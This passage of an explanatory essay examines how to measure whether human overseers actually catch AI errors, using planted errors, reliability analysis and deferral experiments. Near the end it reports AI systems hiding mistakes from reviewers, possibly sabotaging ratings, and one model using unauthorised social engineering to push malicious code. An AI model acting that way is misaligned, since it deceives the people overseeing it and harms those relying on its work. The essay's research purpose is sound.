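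These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they are mostly compatible with Green's proposal. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review both. The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Under most current policies, an agency can assume that oversight works until someone shows otherwise.

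### Comparing the person, the AI and both

Agencies often report how frequently staff follow an algorithm, but that figure is hard to interpret. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would have agreed with it at that rate, but so would officers who changed one in 20 assessments at random.

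A proper test compares three arrangements on cases whose correct answers are known: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person overseeing the AI. Researchers should assign cases or reviewers to each arrangement at random, so that one group doesn't get the easier work. Leaving out an arrangement can give a misleading result. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, the AI 90%, and the two together 87%. A hospital that compared only the doctor alone with the two together would conclude that the combination works well, and would miss that her oversight makes the AI's results worse.

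A test also has to count the correct answers that the overseer changes, because these can outnumber the mistakes she fixes. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. The overseer fixes 70 of them but wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,900 correct answers, which adds 198 errors. The total rises from 100 to 228.

She overrode the AI 268 times, and 74% of those overrides were mistakes. Someone who looked only at the 70% of AI errors she caught, or at her 98% accuracy on the AI's correct answers, would think she was doing well. But the AI gave 99 times as many correct answers as wrong ones, so overriding just 2% of the correct ones introduced more errors than she fixed.

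In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that the overseer fixes, and w the share of correct answers that she wrongly overrides. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

$$c\,e > w\,(1-e).$$

With c at 70% and w at 2%, her oversight helps only if the AI is wrong in more than about 2.8% of cases. The table shows how the same overseer would do with worse and better AI systems.

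| Errors by the AI alone (in 10,000 cases) | Left after oversight | Added by the overseer | Total with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 190 | 340 |
| 280 | 84 | 194 | 278 |
| 100 | 30 | 198 | 228 |
| 10 | 3 | 200 | 203 |

An overseer who was useful when a hospital installed its AI could therefore become harmful after an update that makes the AI more accurate, even if her own performance stays the same. Her performance might even decline, since people pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right. For the AI that makes 100 errors, she would need to override fewer than about 0.7% of correct answers to do any good. The hospital could try to reach that rate by letting her override only when she is very sure, or by sending each override to a second reader.

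However, more errors do not always mean more harm. Suppose the AI's 100 errors are all missed cancers and the overseer's 198 are all needless follow-up scans. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless scan, the AI alone causes 1,000 units of harm. With oversight, the 30 remaining missed cancers and the 198 needless scans cause 498 units, so oversight roughly halves the harm while more than doubling the errors. In this example, oversight reduces harm if a missed cancer is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a needless scan.

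The hospital should choose these weights before it sees the results. If it chose them afterward, it could make almost any form of oversight look beneficial. It should also look at who is harmed, because two overseers could have identical totals even if one made most of her wrongful overrides on patients from a single ethnic group.

### Planting known errors

When an AI is usually right, planting errors is a faster way to test the overseer than waiting for real mistakes. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as inserting fictional weapons into x-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately showing the screener whether she caught them. This keeps each screener alert and records how often she misses a threat.

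It takes more planted errors than one might expect to support a strong claim. If an overseer misses 5% of errors, the chance that she catches all of n planted errors is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, because

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485.$$

A hospital needs about 60 planted errors, all caught, to claim with 95% confidence that an overseer's miss rate is below 5%. If the overseer misses one, the hospital needs 93 for the same claim, and if she misses two, it needs 124. To claim a miss rate below 1%, it would need 299 with none missed.

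Even a good overseer may fail such a test. Someone who misses only 2% of errors has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. A hospital that expects some misses should therefore plan for well over 100 planted errors and decide in advance how many misses it will accept.

Pooling several people's results can hide a weak reviewer. Suppose 12 radiologists each see five planted errors and together they catch all 60. The hospital can claim that the group's average miss rate is low, but a radiologist who misses 20% of errors would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all five of hers.

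How often the planted errors appear also matters. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, a test with 60 errors needs 6,000 cases. Putting an error in every second case would be quicker, but would probably make the overseer look better than she is. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test with frequent errors measures how well the overseer spots mistakes when she expects them, but in real use she usually expects the AI to be right.

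The planted errors should also resemble the AI's real ones. Glaring mistakes, such as a report that names the wrong lung, are easy to invent, but an overseer who catches all of them may still miss a subtle tumor. The best source is probably errors that the AI made on earlier patients and the hospital discovered only later. These will not include errors that nobody has noticed. Following up a random sample of apparently normal cases would uncover some of those, but no method would find them all.

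Measuring wrongful overrides requires a separate test, using cases where the AI is known to be right. In the worked example, the overseer has to override fewer than 0.7% of correct answers. To show this with 95% confidence, she would have to review about 420 correct answers without overriding any. If she overrode even a few, the test would require many more cases. Hospitals can collect these cases easily because most of the AI's answers are correct.

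A hospital must also stop planted errors from affecting real patients. It could use old scans whose outcomes are known, and remove them from the system as soon as the overseer has responded. When an AI agent works step by step, a planted error is harder to contain because the agent's next action may depend on it. Testing in a copy of the real system would avoid this danger, but overseers who know nothing is at stake may be less careful.

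Some organizations instead review a sample of finished decisions, which is better for measuring oversight than for providing it. Sampling is cheaper, and a random sample can give a fair estimate of how many errors get through. But as the EDPS points out, reviewers then find an error only after it may have caused harm, and they never see the cases outside the sample.

### What experiments find on average

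The largest review of experiments on people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review reports results in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

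| Comparison | Average effect of combining (g) |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| Same, where AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| Same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |
| Same, for tasks of choosing an answer | −0.27 |
| Same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (uncertainty range −0.39 to −0.07). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, but those results differed significantly from the results on tasks that involved choosing an answer. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

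The most important factor for oversight is whether people or the AI perform better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This pattern is discouraging for oversight because developers usually introduce AI for tasks where it outperforms people, and on those tasks human involvement tended to lower accuracy.

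There are good reasons not to apply the average loss of 0.23 to every system. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital. Many participants were members of the public working on short, unfamiliar tasks. Most experiments had the person consider the AI's advice on every case. Only three divided the work in advance, although giving each case to either the person or the AI, depending on which is better at it, is one of the most promising ways to combine them.

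Comparing the combination with the better of the two also makes it look slightly worse than it is. Suppose people alone, AI alone and the two together would each be right 80% of the time, and each measurement has a typical error of 2 percentage points. Because of measurement error, the higher of the first two measurements will be about 81.1% on average, so the combination will seem to lose about 1 point even though it is equally accurate. This effect is largest when people and the AI are about equally good, so it probably can't explain the much bigger losses where the AI was clearly better.

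A further objection is that oversight is meant to prevent serious harm, not to raise average accuracy. A person might lower average accuracy slightly but prevent a few disasters, as in the example of missed cancers and needless scans. Most of these experiments weighted all mistakes equally, so they can't show whether oversight reduces serious harm. But few organizations that defend oversight for this reason have measured the disasters it prevents.

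Nearly all of the experiments also came before the current generation of language models. Later results have been broadly similar where the AI is much stronger than the person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, for example, gained almost nothing by adding people's answers to those of GPT-5-mini. In the study of dangerous commands, testers rejected 13.6% of them, while an automated check blocked 89%. If a person reviewed the commands that the check let through and caught 13.6% of those, the two together would stop 90.5%. The extra 1.5 points might be worth having if each dangerous command could destroy a company's data, but they add much less protection than "human approval" suggests.

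Evidence from working hospitals is more favorable to combining people and AI. In the German screening study PRAIM, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it. But this does not show whether the radiologists' oversight improved on the AI's own decisions. Few hospitals would be willing to test this by letting an AI decide alone, but they could estimate the answer safely by recording the AI's prediction for every patient and comparing both the prediction and the final decision with the eventual diagnosis.

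### Human reliability analysis

Industries such as nuclear power have been estimating the effects of human error for decades. Before a plant can operate, its owner may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A hospital making a safety case for a medical AI might claim that missed cancers will stay below a certain rate, and cite the radiologist's review as one reason. It would then have to say how much of the AI's error the review will remove.

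Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make errors in the actions that safety depends on, such as noticing a falling water level and opening a valve. Analysts list these actions, give each a typical error rate, adjust it for the working conditions, and enter the result in a model of how the plant could fail. In SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses, the starting rate is 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. High stress multiplies the rate by 2 and a poorly designed display by 10, so an operator who has to diagnose a fault under both conditions would have an error rate of 20%.

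The starting rates would be badly wrong for AI oversight. The testers who approved dangerous commands failed to reject 86% of them, so an analyst who began at 1% would have had to multiply that rate by 86. But the list of conditions is useful because it includes available time, task difficulty, training, procedures, fatigue and interface quality, all of which could affect someone reviewing an AI's output. A hospital could use the list to decide which conditions to vary in a test. For example, it could measure the miss rate at 50 scans a day and again at 100.

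The older method THERP, published in its standard form in 1983, also offers a way to estimate the value of a second reviewer. This matters because the AI Act requires two people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The EDPS recommends a "four-eyes principle" for other critical decisions too. THERP assigns one of five levels of dependence between two people and calculates how likely the second is to err if the first already has. If N is the second person's usual error rate, high dependence raises it to

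$$\frac{1+N}{2}.$$

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and each of two reviewers would miss 30% of them when working alone.

| Dependence between reviewers | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9 |
| Low | 33.5% | 10 |
| Moderate | 40% | 12 |
| High | 65% | 20 |
| Complete | 100% | 30 |

Assuming independence could thus make a safety case look more than twice as strong as it should. The Dutch breast-screening figures suggest that high dependence can be realistic even when reviewers don't see each other's verdicts. The first readers missed 29% of cancers, and the second readers missed 67% of those. That is close to the 65% that THERP's formula gives for high dependence, though the match may be partly chance.

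Aviation relies more on repeated observation than on calculated error rates. Airlines regularly test pilots in simulators, including on emergencies that few of them will ever face. Some also place trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record the crew's mistakes and whether the crew catch them. Both practices could transfer to AI oversight. A simulator could present a radiologist with an AI that has stopped working properly, as in the heart-sound experiment, and an observer could see whether she opens each scan or only reads the AI's report.

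However, some important conditions differ. A nuclear operator usually has an alarm that signals a problem and a written procedure that specifies the right response. Someone checking an AI's diagnosis often has neither, because noticing the error is the whole task. A reactor also stays much the same for years, which gives analysts time to collect data. An AI developer may release several versions in a year, each with different mistakes, so a miss rate measured on the old version may not hold for the new one.

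Unlike a reactor's faults, an AI's errors can also adapt to what its overseers overlook. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train an AI on human approval, the errors that survive are disproportionately those that reviewers can't see. A more capable AI might learn to hide its mistakes. An overseer's past record would then overstate how well she will do, and the planted errors would have to come from people or programs trying to get past her.

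Human reliability analysis is not very precise even in its own field. An international study compared several methods' predictions with the performance of real crews in a reactor simulator, and the predictions varied considerably, sometimes between teams using the same method. A safety case for AI oversight should therefore rely on direct tests wherever possible, and use these methods mainly to choose what to test and to estimate how far two reviewers' errors might overlap.

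The safety case should interpret tests of human oversight cautiously. If a hospital's overseers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 59%. The safety case should then assume that they will catch 59% of errors on scans and at workloads like those in the test. It should also state which changes would invalidate the claim, such as a new version of the AI or a rise in the number of scans each person reads.

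## The research needed from psychology, interaction design and machine learning

A hospital's evidence that its overseers catch the AI's errors may no longer hold when the software, the display or the mix of cases changes. Usually, psychologists and statisticians model how people err, interaction designers choose what people see, and machine-learning researchers write the rule for which cases go to people. Each group's choices alter the data the other two rely on, so no group can settle its part without the others.

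### How one change leads to another

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes such a chain of effects at Google DeepMind. An AI fact-checker and paid online raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6%. The researchers then applied a deferral rule in which the AI decided when its confidence was above 62%, and people decided the other 280 sentences.

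Those 280 were harder for both people and the AI. People got 71.3% of them right (about 200), and the AI got 60.5%. A developer who relied on people's overall accuracy would have expected them to get 226 right. The gain over the AI alone was therefore 1.6 percentage points instead of the expected 2.9.

The new mix of cases also changed which display worked best. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of AI assistance on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Only one significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. It showed the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right, but worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the other displays did better than the evidence alone.

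With the evidence display and several raters per sentence, people's accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5% and the whole system's to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the gain, since earlier participants could take part again. It might be worth asking people this accurate about more sentences, which would change the mix of cases again.

In a later round, experienced raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The evidence display no longer helped them significantly, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate, so an error model from the first round would have been out of date. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably overstates the gain slightly.

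The same handover can affect staff in different roles differently. In Jabbour and colleagues' study of withholding predictions, wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners by 18 points and that of doctors by 10. Withholding those predictions recovered 13 of the 18 points for physician assistants and nurse practitioners, but only 2 of the 10 for doctors. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that a rule tuned on one group of staff could work poorly for another.

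Engineers often build interacting parts separately, test the whole and then adjust it. This works well when the full test is easy to repeat, or when people hardly affect the result, as in choosing the better of two short video clips. But testing human oversight can take hundreds of people each time, so a team can try only a few combinations of parts. The team therefore needs members who can predict which displays will mislead people as well as members who can write the deferral rule.

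### Calls for joint work since 2019

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) was an influential early call for this work. It focused on debate between AI systems with a human judge. Irving and Askell expected debate to help a careful judge reach better answers, but thought it might lead a biased judge to worse ones. Because language models could not yet debate well, Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge.

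Irving and Askell's own informal trials showed how easily debate experiments go wrong. In one, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions. Their open research questions included how well people judge by default, how to identify or train good judges, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. They also wanted to know which questions and styles of debate are easiest to judge, and whether teams do better than individuals. They admitted that, without experience outside machine learning, they could not specify all the experiments they needed.

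Jain and colleagues answer a few of these questions for fact-checking. Majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, and practice raised it by more. A one-round debate neither improved accuracy nor misled raters when the AI was wrong, but they may have ignored it because it put twice as much text on the screen as any other display.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has since turned the call into a set of research problems. Its agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists open questions, including whether developers should give confident ratings more weight, let raters discuss a case first, or give them longer to think. More time per rating means fewer ratings, and a good rater would decide quickly on very hard cases as well as very easy ones. The agenda also calls for human trials of debate rules that are still mostly theoretical. One trial would test whether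 small changes to the inputs produce very different verdicts.

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has had only a "limited role" in shaping the most advanced AI systems. They ask what AI should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how AI changes people's values, and what human feedback measures.

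UK AISI assumes that each AI output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover, so researchers can score raters against it. But Voudouris and colleagues argue that human values depend on context and change over time. If so, some ratings have no fixed answer to score against. Experiments on rater accuracy are therefore well suited to code and diagnoses, but less suited to moral or political questions.

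Funding has grown, but it is unclear how much of it pays for experiments on overseers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced 60 grants on 20 February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and reports more than 800 applications. It lists cognitive science among the fields supported, but none of the three projects it describes studies human raters. According to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), one grant went to two economists for work on human-AI interaction and trust.

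UK AISI had promised another round of grants for the summer but now considers a similar program unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants should follow (*The Alignment Project*). In the United States, NSF's *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* describes a grant to study how developers should interpret people's choices between AI outputs.

### Four studies that would settle practical questions

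One question from UK AISI's agenda is whether confidence-weighted feedback trains better models. Suppose two raters prefer answer A, each 60% sure, and a third prefers B and is 90% sure. If their confidence is accurate and they err independently, B has an 80% chance of being better. But if people who say "90%" are right only 65% of the time, A has a 55% chance of being better. Weighting by confidence could therefore help or harm training, depending on how accurate the raters' confidence is.

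To find out, researchers could recruit 400 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers to questions that experts have already settled. Half would only choose, and half would also state their confidence, with equal paid time for both groups. The researchers would then train four models:

- one on the plain choices
- one on choices weighted by stated confidence
- one on choices weighted by confidence that software has corrected, using 20 test questions per rater
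- one with the confidence weights shuffled at random among the choices.

Each model would be scored on its accuracy on new questions, with a separate score for questions that most raters answered confidently but wrongly. Weighting would be worth adopting if a weighted model beat both the shuffled model and the plain model, which would have had more comparisons to learn from. If it beat only the shuffled model, the confidence ratings would contain useful information, but not enough to justify the time spent collecting them.

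Another study could test whether a correction fitted to a person's confidence ratings on one interface still works on another. Halving a person's log-odds turns a stated 90% into 75%, which may be right for someone who is overconfident when dragging a bar. If she is well calibrated when typing a number, the same correction adds a 15-point error. Two hundred radiographers and medical students could judge 100 images with known diagnoses, and software would then fit a correction for each person. Everyone would next judge 100 new images, with a random half of the participants keeping the original interface and the rest switching to typed percentages or a screen that also shows the AI's evidence.

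Researchers would refit the correction on half of the new images. On the other half, they would compare the calibration error of the answers with no correction, with the old correction and with the refitted one. If the old correction kept at least 80% of the benefit of refitting, developers could reuse it. If it did worse than no correction, each redesign would require new test cases. Results from the people who kept the old interface would show how much of any change was due to practice.

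It is also unclear whether deferral rules trained on simulated experts work with real ones. Mou and colleagues found similar gains with simulated annotators and with recordings of real annotators' answers, but recorded answers can't show how people respond when they know a model has deferred.

In a live test, 60 radiologists would each work with three deferral rules in random order. Researchers would train one rule on simulated experts with a fixed error rate, one on simulated experts who tire and struggle with hard scans, and one on the radiologists' own past answers. Half of the radiologists would see a message when the AI had deferred, and the other half would see the same scans without it. Researchers would measure the harm from errors across all scans, including those the model read itself, using weights for missed disease and false alarms chosen in advance. Simulation would be good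 enough if a rule trained on it reduced harm, compared with the model alone, by at least three quarters as much as the rule trained on real answers did. Comparing the two groups would show how much the message contributed to any shortfall.

The last study would test whether an error model learned in one hospital holds in another. Suppose a radiologist catches 80% of disease and clears 90% of healthy patients. If 2% of patients have the disease, a patient she flags has a 14% chance of having it. If radiologists at a second hospital with the same disease rate use a stricter threshold, catching 68% of disease and clearing 95% of healthy patients, the chance is 22%. A formula can adjust for how common the disease is, but not for an unknown difference in radiologists' thresholds.

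Ten radiologists at each of six hospitals could read the same 200 scans, plus 200 from their own hospital with known outcomes. The shared scans would let researchers separate differences between readers from differences between patients. Researchers would fit a model at one hospital that predicts errors from the type of scan, its difficulty and the time of day. At the other hospitals, they would compare how well three models predict which new readings are wrong: the original model, the same model updated with 20 local test cases per reader, and a model fitted locally. If the updated model did nearly as well as the local one, a hospital could start with a borrowed model and a short test. If the borrowed model predicted no better than a single average error rate, each hospital would have to collect its own data.

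### Whether enough data makes theory unnecessary

Some of the best results so far use very little psychology. Epping and colleagues improved medical labels with a two-number correction that doesn't explain why people are overconfident. Jain and colleagues' threshold required only a record of who was right at each level of AI confidence. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for those tasks.

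But collecting more data in the same way repeats any bias in the method. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. If raters favored the answer on the right as strongly, and the software always put a new chatbot's answers on that side, the new chatbot would seem much better than an identical old one. Swapping sides at random would fix this, but someone first has to suspect that position matters.

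Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that when raters have no settled opinion, or their answers depend on the wording of the question, training harder on their ratings only fits the model more closely to measurement error. They add that the inconsistency they found leaned in one direction.

Psychological theory can be wrong too. It suggests that doctors who commit to an answer first should be better at resisting bad advice, but those in the heart-sound experiment were not. Data alone may be enough when the answers are known and the conditions stay the same. When developers plan to change the conditions, they can use theory to anticipate what might go wrong, but they need an experiment to check.

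### Whether language models can stand in for participants

Simulated participants would make all four studies faster and cheaper. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) calls for help from psychology, philosophy and several other fields, and expresses the hope that better models of people will let researchers test small changes to an algorithm without a new user study. Centaur's results suggest this is realistic for tasks like those in its training data.

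Predicting a particular person is harder. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave a language model extensive information about real people and asked it to answer as each of them would. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the simulated answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones, and they varied less. This is a serious weakness for oversight research, which has to predict who will make a mistake and when. Binz's planned talk for the 2026 workshop was titled "Post-training makes language models less human-like". Post-training turns a language model into a helpful assistant, so the models that are most convenient for researchers may be among the worst substitutes for people.

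A compromise is to use many simulated answers and correct them with a few real ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies training data that combines many cheap AI labels, which may differ from human preferences, with fewer human labels. Suppose an AI judge picks answer A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On 500 other comparisons that people also judge, the AI picks A 60% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. Subtracting this 8-point difference from the 60% for the larger set gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

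The correction removes the bias but may save little human effort. If the AI and the people disagree on 20% of the shared comparisons, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 600 human comparisons, so the 10,000 AI labels save people only about 100 comparisons. If they disagree on 10%, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,200 human comparisons. Researchers have to collect some human comparisons to find out the disagreement rate.

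Simulating participants with language models seems most useful for finding flaws in a study before anyone pays real participants. It is a poor way to test whether people behave as the simulation assumes. No simulation built on clinicians' unaided decisions would have predicted that clinicians would miss more treatments after the AI deferred.

### Whether better AI makes the human redundant

In Jain and colleagues' study, people decided only 15% of the sentences. When people judged every sentence with the AI's help, they were less accurate than the AI alone. If a future AI matched people on that 15%, asking them would no longer improve accuracy. This may already have happened for some tasks, since an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

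Jain and colleagues still expect people to be needed. They suggest that people and AI will keep different weaknesses, so a pair will be harder to fool than either alone. This may be true of some tasks and not others, and only repeated testing can show which. They also argue that people are right by definition about what people want. This argument is stronger, but it supports consulting people about their values, not having them check every diagnosis. A hurried rating may also misrepresent what someone wants.

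Their remaining argument is that an AI rater might sabotage its own ratings, so people need an independent way to monitor it. Recent events show that this worry is not just theoretical, but they also show that a model can try to manipulate people. UK AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering without permission to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

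Better AI weakens the case for having people review individual decisions, but research on people is still needed because they may spend more of their time setting standards and auditing AI raters. Deciding when to stop human review also requires evidence that the AI does at least as well without it.

### Practical obstacles

The cost of a study depends mostly on who can do the task. UK AISI's studies of how AI influences people have involved over 80,000 participants in two years, which shows that large samples are possible when participants need no special skill. Jain and colleagues recruited for nearly 7,000 hours of rating. At $15 an hour, that would cost about $104,000. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians $50 for about 20 minutes, and at that rate the same hours would cost over $1 million.

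Even well-funded studies can't always get enough of experts' time. Specialists have patients to see, and researchers need them both to take part in studies and to establish the right answers. For example, several physicians reviewed the records behind Jabbour and colleagues' 45 cases. Jain and colleagues warn that reliable expert answers will become harder to collect as AI improves, and that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. Medical researchers can partly avoid this problem by using old cases whose outcomes are known.

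Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Bridgers (2024) described the DeepMind fact-checking project in a July talk, *Scalable Oversight*, but had no results to share. The paper appeared 15 months later. A medical trial that follows patients can take years, by which time the hospital may be using different software. Jain and colleagues recommend developing repeatable procedures. A hospital could keep a panel of readers and a private set of test cases, run a short test after each update, and save full trials for major changes.

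Different publishing customs make this research harder. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences with fixed deadlines and often reward new methods. Psychologists and medical researchers publish mostly in journals, where review can take many months, and increasingly register their hypotheses before collecting data. Machine-learning researchers may see a careful repeat of an old experiment with a new model as unoriginal, and the model may be obsolete by the time a psychology or medical journal publishes the study. Journals could help by reviewing and accepting a study's design before the researchers collect any data. The researchers could then use whichever model was current and publish the result even if the method they tested failed.
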